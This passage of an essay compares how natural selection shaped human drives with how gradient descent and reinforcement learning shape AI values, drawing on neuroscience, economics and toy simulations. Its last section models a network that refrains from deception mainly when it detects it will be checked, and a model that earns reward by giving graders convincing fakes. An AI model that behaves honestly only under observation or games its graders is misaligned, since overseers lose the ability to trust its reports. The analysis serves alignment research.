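Turner agreed that imprinting happens but denied that it shows a genome finding a learned concept, because imprinting starts from things the senses detect directly. When another reader suggested rough proxies for more abstract concepts, Turner asked what signal would coincide with the concept "someone is cheating me" reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheaters. Turner had considered candidates, such as physical signs of anger, and found them implausible. Cannell replied to Turner's doubts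 about reliability that the method works only when an animal's early surroundings are normal, and that it fails in the ways he would expect.

Proxy matching therefore explains imprinting well and attraction fairly well. It is weakest for the abstract social concepts that puzzled Sutskever, where the proposed proxies are mostly guesses.

### Signals from inside the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Turner's essay overlooks the long history before the cortex. Animals without anything like a cortex already looked for food and mates and avoided danger, using chemical and neural control systems that had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. When evolution added a large learning system, it could connect it to these older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, without having to attach goals to raw sights and sounds.

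In Kulveit's example, a person sees a lion. The learned system recognizes it, older systems release chemicals and change the heart rate, and the learned system senses those changes. Because the learned system is constantly learning to predict the body's state, it comes to associate the concept of a lion with fear. Kulveit describes an innate goal as a prediction that learning cannot revise, such as "I am not hungry", which the rest of the brain works to make true. He concludes that the genome can access many concepts that matter for survival, since the brain learned them partly to predict bodily signals.

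Turner agreed that the older circuitry deserved more attention, but asked how anyone knew that it gave the genome access to abstract concepts, and didn't see how it made love for one's family easier to explain. The salt experiments fit Kulveit's account well, because an internal signal of low sodium changed what a learned cue made the rats want. Fear and hunger fit too, but the account assumes that the body already responds to the thing in question. It can explain why the thought of an armed stranger is frightening once a person has learned that weapons hurt, but not what first made disapproval feel bad. That needs some innate trigger, which Kulveit doesn't identify.

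### Learned predictors of innate reactions

Byrnes has developed the most detailed answer. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate reactions and produces rewards. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, at first produces little of use and learns throughout life. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Byrnes roughly estimates that 96% of the brain learns from scratch.

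Part of what the learning subsystem learns is to predict the steering subsystem. Byrnes calls the predictors Thought Assessors. Each is tied to one innate signal, such as flinching, crying or tasting salt, and receives input from many neurons that represent what the animal is thinking about. In its simplest form, such a predictor would compute

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the activity of one input neuron and each w is the strength of its connection. If y is the innate signal that follows, every connection then changes by

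change in wᵢ = learning rate × (y − p) × xᵢ

Connections from neurons that were active just before an unpredicted reaction get stronger. The genome has to specify which innate signal trains the predictor and where the predictor's output goes, but not which inputs matter, because each brain learns that separately. This is how the proposal avoids the problem of information inaccessibility, and it would work equally well if the relevant neurons were in an unusual place or in the other hemisphere.

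In a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone explained the idea using the example of a spider. When something small, dark and fast moves toward a person's skin, the innate visual system detects it, and the person flinches and receives a negative reward. Ordinary reward learning teaches them to avoid similar situations. A predictor, perhaps in the amygdala (a structure involved in fear), also learns which thoughts came shortly before the flinch, including the concept of a spider. Later, someone tells the person that there is a spider on their back. They see nothing, but the word activates the concept, which activates the predictor, and they feel the same alarm. The innate circuit still detects only small, dark, fast-moving things, so the response to the word depends on the learned concept.

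A reader of Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* asked why people don't become afraid of exercise bikes after a spider lands on an old one in a basement. Byrnes agrees that after one such event the bike, the basement and the lighting each become weak evidence of danger, though probably too weak to notice. Spiders on five bikes in five different places would make the association strong, and many harmless encounters with bikes would erase it. The update rule above produces this pattern because it spreads credit over everything active at the time and corrects itself when the predicted reaction doesn't come.

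The same design could explain the salt experiments. A predictor for the taste of salt learns that the lever means salt. When sodium runs low, even for the first time, the hypothalamus can turn that prediction into a want, because the prediction is already there and only the evaluation of salt has changed. The experiments show that brains do something like this, but they don't show that the parts are the ones Byrnes describes.

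Explaining the social desires that Sutskever discusses takes a further step. Marblestone imagines being embarrassed because Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, heard him describe LeCun's theory badly on a podcast. Evolution could not have built in the concept of LeCun or of a podcast, so an innate circuit for shame needs a signal that it can detect without either concept.

Byrnes thinks the signal comes from concepts of feeling. A child first learns the concept of pleasure from its own feelings, and a predictor learns to connect that concept with the body's innate pleasure signal. The child also learns that pleasure goes with smiling, so someone else's smile weakly activates the concept and, through it, the predictor. An innate reflex responds to the presence of other people, which lets the steering subsystem treat the predictor's signal as information about the other person. The predictor's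 learning rate falls to zero at such moments, because the child's own body isn't feeling the pleasure and the predictor would otherwise gradually unlearn the connection.

This process produces a signal like "that person seems pleased" that an innate circuit can use. Byrnes proposes a circuit that makes a friend's apparent pleasure rewarding and an enemy's unpleasant, and he thinks this circuit gives rise to a desire to be liked and admired. He thinks the desire is innate because children show it very early and people feel it even when it brings them no benefit. For example, he would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. He also notes that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which counts against theories in which innate circuits depend mainly on seeing faces.

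Two studies of cell types in the mouse brain support this general picture. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) sorted about 4.4 million cells from 92 locations into 4,998 types by the gene activity in their nuclei. Diversity was measured by how many types it took to account for 95% of the cell signatures mapped in each region. It was greatest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and two parts of the brainstem, the pons and medulla. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) found 5,322 types. The upper part of the brain, which includes the cortex, had fewer types of neuron, and these differed greatly from one another, while the lower part had more types that were closely related.

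Marblestone argues that Byrnes's division predicts this. A learning system can repeat one design many times, but an innate reaction needs a particular neuron to connect to another without any learning, and that probably requires cells with their own molecular tags. I think the atlases are only moderate support, because the midbrain and brainstem also control breathing, posture and sleep, which need many specialized cells whether or not these regions teach the cortex anything, and because neither atlas measured how the cells affect learning.

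Other evidence is closer to the proposed mechanism. Marblestone's essay cites two studies that located mouse hypothalamus neurons involved in loneliness and mating. Marblestone also notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a song remembered from an adult tutor. This reward signal depends on something the bird learned, so innate machinery can evidently use learned content when there is a dedicated place to store it.

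The prediction-error signals, the innate visual system and the hypothalamic circuits for hunger and social behavior are established neuroscience. It is also well established that learned cues can trigger innate reactions, which psychologists have studied since Pavlov. Researchers disagree about how much of the cortex learns from scratch. The claim that hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors exist and the account of how brains read other people's feelings are conjecture. Marblestone says that Byrnes's hypotheses are not fully worked out and that testing them would probably take large brain-mapping projects. Byrnes says that if the puzzle had no solution within his model, it would be right to drop the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch.

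If he is right, Turner's third statement is true in the sense Turner intended, but it matters less than it seems to. The genome would contain no pointer to the concept of a colleague, but an innate reaction would still reliably become connected to that concept, though the connection would only be as good as the innate signal that trained it.

### Sibling aversion: a constraint with a cue

Most people feel a strong aversion to sex with a brother or sister. Selection would have favored this aversion because children of close relatives more often inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. But no sense organ detects whether two people have the same parents.

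In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), the psychologists Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides looked for the cues people use to recognize their siblings. They asked participants about their childhoods, how much they did for their siblings and how disgusting they found the idea of sex with them. Two cues predicted both generosity toward a sibling and aversion to sex with them. The first was having seen one's own mother care for the sibling as a newborn. When that cue was missing, as it always is for the younger child, the number of years the two had lived together as children mattered. The same cues would predict both responses if the brain kept a single running estimate of kinship for each familiar person.

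On this account, genes would build a system that registers a mother caring for a baby and the continued presence of another child. The brain learns to recognize that child as an individual. Over the years the system raises its kinship estimate for the child, and by adulthood a high estimate makes the thought of sex with that person disgusting. A moral objection to incest in general, which the study also measured, comes later and can draw on the same feeling. The evidence for the early and late steps comes from questionnaires. No one has identified the circuit in between, though Cannell counts it among his examples of proxy matching.

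Sexual aversion to siblings can arise between unrelated people and fail to arise between actual siblings. Unrelated children who grew up together in communal groups on Israeli kibbutzim rarely married one another as adults. In Taiwan, some families used to adopt a small girl and raise her as their son's future wife, and these marriages produced fewer children and more divorces than marriages between people who met as adults. Siblings who grew up apart can feel attracted to each other when they meet as adults, even when they know they are related. The aversion depends on childhood cues, such as growing up together, and later knowledge of who is related doesn't reliably correct it.

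The aversion is also quite reliable where the cue is present. Nearly everyone in an ordinary family develops it with little or no instruction, and it doesn't seem to weaken as people become more intelligent or learn about genetics and contraception. The disgust generally remains even when two siblings cannot have children together and the physical reason for it is gone. Selection produced a durable constraint, though its scope depends on the cue.

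### Honesty: a constraint without one

For other constraints, the cues available to the genome vary in reliability. The table lists a few of these constraints, with cases where the cue fails.

| Constraint | Possible innate cue | Where the cue goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mate with siblings | Shared childhood, or a mother's care for a newborn | Siblings raised apart, and unrelated children raised together |
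| Don't eat spoiled food | Foul smell | Odorless toxins, and strong cheeses |
| Don't step off a cliff | The sight of a drop | A glass floor |
| Don't hurt a friend | Cries and other signs of distress | Harm that the friend never notices |
| Don't deceive | None | |

Deception has no cue because it depends on the difference between what a speaker believes and what the speaker wants a listener to believe. A lie can sound exactly like an honest mistake, and a person can deceive with true statements. An innate circuit that reacted to deception would have to detect what the speaker believes and intends, which is the kind of learned content that Turner considers inaccessible to the genome.

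Byrnes similarly argues that innate social reactions can respond to what another person seems to feel, but not directly to what that person sees or thinks. The steering subsystem has its own signals for pain, arousal and pleasure, so it can use predictions about any of them, but it has no signal for believing something false.

Selection could still have favored honesty indirectly, through feelings. Byrnes observes that his guilt over disappointing a friend is strongest when he imagines the friend's disappointment. A liar can imagine that disappointment even when nobody will ever find out, so this guilt would be more than a fear of getting caught. But it would depend on the listener's feelings, not on whether the speaker told the truth. We should then expect people to resist lies that hurt a friend and to be much more relaxed about flattering lies, lies to an enemy or lies to a tax office,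 which is roughly how people behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares conjecture that genes made our ancestors care about honesty because that was simpler than encoding a guide to lying. If Turner or Byrnes is right, such genes could not have worked by detecting lies. They could have strengthened guilt or the desire to be liked, and each child would then have learned from parents and neighbors that lying is wrong. Some people refuse to lie even when the truth hurts a friend and a lie would please everyone. On this account, they would have learned that constraint mostly during their own lives.

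## Why selection did not build a desire for fitness

Selection gave most people a lasting aversion to sex with their siblings, because a shared childhood was a usable sign of kinship, but it did not give them an overriding desire for fitness. Researchers have offered four explanations: ancestral humans may have lacked the concept of fitness, an innate model of it may have been too long to encode, feedback on fitness may come too late, and a desire for fitness may have served the genes worse than desires for its proxies. All four could be true, but they make different predictions.

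### The missing concept

Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that selection could not favor a desire for inclusive genetic fitness because no ancestral human had the concept. A trait can spread only if some individuals have more of it than others. Without the concept, nobody valued fitness more than anyone else did, and no mutation could make its carriers value it more. Alex Turner adds that if people learn by reward strengthening the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about fitness can never come to value it.

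On this account, selection could begin to favor a desire for fitness only after the idea of inclusive fitness became common, and only if people then differed, for genetic reasons, in how much they cared about it. Biologists worked out the idea in the 1960s, so it is only two or three generations old.

The missing-concept argument is strongest for fitness in the textbook sense. Ancestral people surely had related ideas, such as a large family or a long line of descendants, and anyone can count grandchildren. Someone whose main aim was to have as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have come close to pursuing fitness. Pope accepts that such ideas existed and notes that people value them more readily than fitness itself. But the missing concept doesn't explain why most people who want grandchildren also want comfort and status, and often put those first.

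### The length of an innate model

To pursue a goal, an agent needs a model of the goal and of how its actions affect it. The genome can leave out whatever parts of that model the agent will learn from experience. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that people learn a great deal about food and pain from experience, so the innate part can be short. Early humans could not learn about fitness from their senses, so the genome would have had to supply that model. A short instruction to have many descendants would not have been enough, because it is useful only to an agent that already understands it.

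The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels use nutrition as an example in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006). They explain that selection can easily make some people like carrots slightly more than others do and keep whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the route from carrots to healthy children. Building in knowledge of vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those affect reproduction would require trial and error over vastly more possibilities. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages, and Samuelson and Swinkels suspect it would still guide people less well than their tastes do.

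If selection did not build a desire for fitness because a model of fitness was too long to encode in the genome, innate wants should mostly concern things people can sense. A desire for fitness should also take less of the genome to encode wherever upbringing reliably teaches the model, as schools now do for many children. The genome would then need only to link the learned concept to reward, but that runs into Turner's problem of information inaccessibility. The explanation also applies only to a fairly accurate model, because any ancestral adult knew roughly where children came from and that children who die young leave no grandchildren.

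### Late and scarce feedback

A person's descendants go on multiplying or dying out long after the person is dead. According to *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, this is why fitness cannot itself guide decisions. Organisms rely instead on signals that arrive soon enough to learn from.

A parent can count children, but there are too few of them to learn much from. Arthur Robson, an economist, called this a small-sample problem in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001). Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, work through a simple case with two ways of living. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual with no innate preference tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more,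 and flips a coin if they tie. It commits to A with probability

(2/3 × 2/3) + ½ × (2/9 + 2/9) = 2/3

so it makes the wrong choice a third of the time. An individual with an innate liking for A always chooses correctly. Leaving aside the offspring from the trials, the learners average 14/9 offspring each and the others 15/9. If the two lineages start out equal, the one with the innate liking will be about twice as large after ten generations.

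If slow feedback is the obstacle, wants should attach to things that happen often and soon after the behavior that caused them, such as meals. But slow feedback only rules out learning a desire for fitness from offspring as a reward, and the desire could still arise in other ways, because people can also plan. A parent doesn't have to lose a child to understand that famine kills children. Some people even care about what happens centuries after their deaths, which one commenter on Pope's essay attributes to thousands of years of cultural change.

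### Why proxies can serve the genes better

In the explanations so far, a desire for fitness would have been useful, but selection could not produce it. Several economists have argued instead that our ancestors knew too little for such a desire to work well, so selection would have acted against a gene that produced it.

They describe the situation as a principal-agent problem. In the usual example, the principal owns a firm and the agent manages it. The manager knows more about the daily business, so the owner leaves many decisions to the manager and writes a contract that rewards good ones. Robson credits the economist Ken Binmore with the idea of treating nature as the principal and the individual as the agent. Nature's "knowledge" means any regularity that lasted long enough for selection to fit genes to it, such as the value of fatty food. The individual knows local facts, such as where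 the food is this week. Unlike an owner, nature can shape what the agent wants but can't explain anything to it.

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012), Rayo and Robson ask what the agent should want. If the individual knew everything that nature knows, the best thing to want would be offspring alone. If genes could store the right response to every local circumstance, the individual could be an automaton. Humans fit neither description, and for them the best utility function (a numerical measure of how much an individual wants each outcome) takes the form

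U = y + α(x, s)

Here y is the number of offspring adjusted for quality, x is what the individual does, and s is information available to natural selection but not to the individual. The term α is a bonus or penalty attached to the action itself. For example, people can't tell that a mate's immune system will affect their children's health, but mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good. The formula still includes offspring, so the design allows for wanting children, but a desire for offspring alone does badly.

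In Robson's model from *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), an individual learns by choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. If their utility function matches the rate at which each payoff produces expected offspring, they can get the best possible result with a simple rule of thumb that uses no beliefs about probabilities. Robson compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue, which could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it had to judge most positions by scores for pieces and their placement. Such scores could come from studying many complete games. A player who cared only about checkmate and could see four moves ahead would have no reason to prefer one opening to another.

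Samuelson and Swinkels work out how strong the bonus should be. Suppose an animal finds food close to a predator. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it leaves, with probability q. It estimates both from noisy signals and has to use the same rule for every kind of signal. Call the true advantage of eating Δ = p − q and the animal's estimate of it δ. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the animal and the pleasure of eating is worth y, so it eats when y + δ is above zero. Selection favors the y for which

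E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The animal should be indifferent between eating and leaving exactly when the two are actually equally good on average. If its judgment is already right in those cases, the best y is zero, and it should want only to reproduce.

In one of their examples, the animal judges leaving poorly. Leaving always has a 1/3 chance of success, but the animal's signal about it is worthless and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The animal sees the chance of success from eating perfectly, and that chance is also equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The best y is then 1/3. With no pleasure in eating, the animal succeeds 50% of the time. With y at 1/3, it succeeds about 52.5% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a perfectly informed animal. The pleasure of eating therefore recovers a little under half of the success lost to the worthless signal.

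This explanation predicts that pleasures and urges will be strongest where an animal would otherwise make mistakes, rather than where the activity matters most. Courtship needs no reward of its own if the animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. An urge should be almost irresistible when the animal's own information is nearly useless, and Samuelson and Swinkels give the need to blink as an example.

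The result depends on the agent not fully understanding how the world works. When an agent does understand this fully, they write, a desire to maximize its expected number of descendants "does strictly better" than wanting food or sex for its own sake. So the advantage of proxies should shrink as understanding grows. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores useful ideas from other evolutionary work, and that human behavior looks somewhat different once they are included. That may weaken the case for a single utility function, but it is hard to see how it would make a desire for fitness more likely, since separate habits for separate situations are even further from such a desire.

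### Simulated learners

Computer simulations can test whether a learner does better when it wants something other than fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave each simulated agent a reward function to learn from and used a separate fitness function to score its whole life. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that gives learners the highest average fitness across many environments.

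In one experiment, an agent lives on a 36-square grid with walls that divide it into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners they occupy change from one agent's life to the next. Fitness goes up by one for every time step in which the agent is not hungry. Eating satisfies hunger for one step. Drinking does not itself increase fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and an agent that has drunk becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent starts knowing nothing and learns from reward over 75,000 steps.

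The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which differed only in the reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| Agent's condition | Fitness gained per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst while the agent was hungry. The penalty also had to be about the right size, and the best value was 0.04. Some reward functions penalized thirst so heavily that the agents didn't eat often enough.

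This result comes from the agent's limited ability to learn. Neither a missing concept nor late feedback can explain it, since the agent senses its hunger directly and gains fitness the moment it eats. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by the same researchers and Jonathan Sorg, makes this clearer. A simulated bird looks for a worm that is always at the end of one of three corridors. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two, and the bird can't see the worm until it gets there. The bird plans using a model of the world that it builds from experience, but the model doesn't track where the bird has recently been, so the bird wrongly expects worms in places where it has eaten before.

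A simulated bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while birds that moved at random ate about 61. Birds with the best reward function ate about 409. That function put a weight of 0.989 on doing things the bird hadn't done recently and 0.147 on eating, so anyone inferring the bird's goal from its reward would conclude that it mainly liked novelty. Singh and colleagues add that a simple reward for fitness would eventually lead to the best behavior, given a long enough life, a stable environment and a good enough learning method.

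In these experiments, the researchers tested reward functions from a list instead of evolving them, and they equated fitness with food. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) is more realistic, because its agents are born, inherit reward functions that mutate, and die. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving. Scarcer food that moved from time to time led to smaller rewards for movement. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food, which suggests that selection keeps a reward steady only when it has a large enough effect on fitness.

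### What modern indifference shows

People today know far more than their ancestors did, so by the economists' reasoning, a desire for fitness would serve their genes better now than it would have then. Nate Soares emphasizes that people still don't adopt this desire. His basic claim in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) is only that people regularly trade off fitness against other values. He separates this from the more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness.

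Selection clearly did not make humans desire fitness above all else. Birth rates fell as incomes rose in the demographic transition, which Rayo and Robson cite as a dramatic sign that people readily give up expected offspring for other things. Sperm banks also have to pay men to donate, when a man who wanted only fitness would pay them. This second example is weaker than it looks, since a reader of Soares's post found that sperm banks accept only 1–10% of applicants.

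One critic replied that some people do plan their lives around the number and quality of their children, but later withdrew the longer version of this reply, *Some humans are fitness maximizers*. A useful point from the discussion of it was that love for one's children may exist because it spread genes, without spreading genes being the parent's reason for loving them.

Modern indifference to fitness largely shows only that people's values had already formed. By the time people learn what fitness is, they already have most of their wants. Learning that selection favored those wants because they spread genes explains where the wants came from but gives nobody a reason to replace them. All four explanations predict this. If someone could explain to Singh's bird that its fitness was the number of worms it ate, the bird would still find novelty rewarding.

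Each generation forms its wants anew, and some children now learn about natural selection while their wants are still developing. Hardly any of them take fitness as an aim. So the lack of a concept of fitness was not the only reason humans did not come to desire it. Innate rewards also had no connection to the concept.

Selection could link the concept of genetic fitness to a desire for it only if people had the concept, they differed genetically in how much they valued fitness, and there were enough generations for the difference to matter. These conditions have never all been met. Some of Soares's critics expect that in a stable environment, people who want descendants for their own sake would gradually become more common. Pope's explanation allows for this, and the indifference of the past few generations is not evidence against it.

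### Whether anything failed

Kaj Sotala thinks it is a mistake to treat fitness as something humans were supposed to pursue. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale color, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder finds all of the first group pale enough to breed, along with 75% of the second and 50% of the third. The pale variant's share of the gene pool rises from 60% to 67.5%. If each breeding moth contributes a hundred sperm or eggs, the pale variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark variant 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was.

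No breeder directs natural selection, and the traits it favors change with the environment. Pollution made dark moths better hidden than light ones, and cleaner air later reversed this. Sotala argues that in humans, selection favored sexual desire, jealousy, and the desire to have and protect children, among other desires, and that most people still have them. People limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before contraception, and foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. On this view, even with contraception, people still weigh children against other goods much as they always did. Sotala takes this as weak evidence that an AI would also keep pursuing whatever its training selected for, especially since developers can keep their criterion constant.

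Sotala is right that no single trait was the target, but the breeder example shows why the worry about training remains. The breeder selects moths that look pale, and half of those with no pale variant pass. A drive can likewise pass selection by producing the right behavior under test conditions. When conditions change, the same drive can produce different behavior, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect from AI training.

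In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell objects that evolution succeeded by its own standard, which he measures by the number of copies of human genes. He puts humans more than four orders of magnitude above a typical species of great ape. He also argues that if intelligence usually led a species away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped having children, but we have found none.

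The commenter TekhneMakre answered that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, regardless of total numbers. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less, and gene B does the reverse. In a species whose environment limits its numbers, A spreads to everyone and B disappears, even if A eventually drives the species extinct. Cannell replied that species and local groups also compete, which works against genes like A, and that humans count as a success on any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre accepted that some selection happens between groups but thinks the vast majority happens within the gene pool.

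TekhneMakre explains the mechanism better. That explanation also weakens a suggestion in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* that a stronger reproductive drive might have left fewer people alive today, because our other drives helped build industrial civilization. Civilization feeds people with weak and strong reproductive drives alike, so it gives genes for a weak drive no advantage over genes for a strong one. A weaker drive could have spread only if it helped its carriers or their relatives, for instance by leaving them more time to care for the children they had.

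Cannell's count still shows that a species can do extremely well for a long time by a measure close to fitness, even if its members don't aim at fitness. It is less clear whether this will last. Another commenter under Cannell's post put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, just above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, and many rich countries are already below that level. Cannell's defenders expect groups that have more children to replace those that have fewer. If they are right, the human population will recover, but only because selection will have changed what people want.

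## What gradient descent sets directly and what it leaves open

Selection could change human wants only through the genome, which had no way to attach a reward to a concept that each brain had yet to learn. Gradient descent changes the network itself. It applies the same rule to every weight w:

w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Gradient descent updates each weight w by the rule w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to w, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The rule has no term for what a weight does or for the network's goals. Developers influence a model's values by choosing the starting network and the data and scores that produce the loss.

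### What each stage of training changes

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word or piece of a word in a vast amount of text. Its loss on each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%. To predict human writing well, a network has to keep track of what words mean, what is true and what sort of person is writing. By the end of pretraining, the weights hold concepts such as honesty and betrayal, and the network can write as both honest and dishonest characters.

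Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss on a much smaller set of texts that developers choose or write, such as conversations in which an assistant admits a mistake. It mostly changes which of the network's abilities and characters appear in a conversation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They taught models the content of Claude's constitution, a document that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Models trained on articles about the constitution recalled it better than models trained on the same content as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the questions and answers partly teach a model that the assistant makes things up when asked about the constitution.

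In reinforcement learning, the network writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. A simple version of the update is

w_new = w_old + η × (reward − average reward) × (slope of log p(answer))

Here p(answer) is the probability the network gave to the answer it wrote. Answers that score better than usual become more likely, and the others become less likely. The network gets one number for a whole answer instead of a separate error for every word, so each example carries much less information. The resulting weight change can also be simple. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that a single pattern of weight changes accounted for more than 99% of models' gains in reasoning. That fits the idea that reinforcement learning often redirects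 abilities the network already has.

Developers therefore have two advantages that evolution lacked. They can adjust every weight of the network that will act, and that network already has the concepts they want to use by the time fine-tuning begins. They don't have to know where those concepts are. If the network represents honesty somewhere, and using that representation would help it predict the answers in the fine-tuning examples, the slopes for the weights that connect the representation to the answers will be nonzero. Training will then strengthen those connections.

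The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* adds that developers can supply as much supervision as they like. Evolution selected only for the spread of genes, and many different sets of drives could achieve that. A model has to match billions of expected outputs, which leaves far less room for surprising solutions. The pessimist replies that fitting the training data doesn't determine what the network will do with inputs unlike that data.

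### One rule and one cue

A network with only two weights is enough to show what the pessimist means. Its output is

o = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The input x₁ is 1 when a rule applies, for instance when the network is about to deceive someone. The input x₂ is 1 when a cue is present, such as a sign that somebody will check the answer. The output measures how firmly the network refrains, and the target is 1. In training, the cue always accompanies the rule, so both inputs are always 1.

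If the loss is half the squared error, L = ½(1 − o)², its slope is −(1 − o)x₁ for w₁ and −(1 − o)x₂ for w₂. Because both inputs are 1, the slopes are equal, and each step adds the same amount, η(1 − o), to both weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both weights starting at zero, the first step takes each weight to 0.1 and the output to 0.2. The second step adds 0.08 to each weight. The steps shrink as the output approaches 1, and both weights converge to 0.5.

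Suppose the network starts at (0.6, 0) because earlier training has already taught it something about the rule. Its output is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of the target. Gradient descent adds 0.2 to each weight, so they end at (0.8, 0.2). If the network starts at (0, 0.6), they end at (0.2, 0.8).

| Starting weights (rule, cue) | Final weights | Output with the cue | Output without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
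| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

All three networks perform perfectly in training, so no test on similar examples could tell them apart, and more training on such examples would not change them. But when the cue disappears, the first network holds back half as firmly as it should, and the third hardly holds back at all. Gradient descent could adjust both weights throughout, but the training data did not favor either one, so the starting weights determined how much each contributed.

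A network that already has the concept of honesty is probably more like the one that started at (0.6, 0), which ends up relying mostly on the rule but also somewhat on the cue.

Developers can fix this if they know what the cue is and can remove it. If they add examples where the rule applies and the cue is absent, still with a target of 1, the only weights that fit all the examples are 1 for the rule and 0 for the cue. But some cues are very hard to remove, such as the presence of a grader. In reinforcement learning, an answer affects the weights only if something grades it, so developers can make an example look ungraded but can't train the model on one that actually is ungraded.

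The cue gets a further advantage if it accompanies many different rules. Suppose there are nine rules, each with its own input, and one cue that appears with all of them. Each rule's weight changes only when that rule comes up, while the cue's weight changes every time. If all the weights start at zero, the cue's weight grows nine times as fast as each rule's, and training ends with 0.1 on each rule and 0.9 on the cue. Reinforcement learning tasks, however varied, are all scored, and *Physics of RL* uses a different toy model to reach a related hypothesis, that more varied reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to reason about how to get reward.

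Reinforcement learning depends on the starting point for another reason too, which is that a model can get a reward only for something it tries. Suppose a model does a task honestly 60% of the time, gives the grader a convincing fake 20% of the time and fails the other 20%. The honest work and the fake each earn a reward of 1, and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. The average push on each strategy is its frequency times the difference between its reward and the average:

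honest work: 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12
convincing fake: 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04
failure: 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16

Training strengthens honest work three times as fast as faking, even though the grader cannot tell them apart. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics". A model that starts out honest therefore has some protection against learning to fake, as long as its graders score honest work as highly as the fakes.

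### Why developers still specify values indirectly

Developers can read and change any weight, but they don't know which weights make a model honest or what to change them to. They have to specify its values indirectly, by choosing the training texts, designing the rewards and building the graders, and then test the model to find out what it learned. Though indirect, each of these steps gives them much more control than evolution had.

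Claude's constitution is an example. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the constitution's principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. A sentence in the constitution affects the texts that Anthropic trains on, and those texts change the weights, but the sentence doesn't become a rule inside the network.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) formalizes this situation. It treats each requirement that developers can train on as a proxy for what they want, with its own examples, loss and performance threshold. It analyzes how many proxies a learner must see before it does well on the rest. The number depends on assumptions about how the seen and unseen proxies are related, and someone still has to choose meaningful proxies. In the two-weight network, a thousand examples with the cue present amount to one requirement, and a single example without the cue adds another.

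### A narrow flaw that spreads

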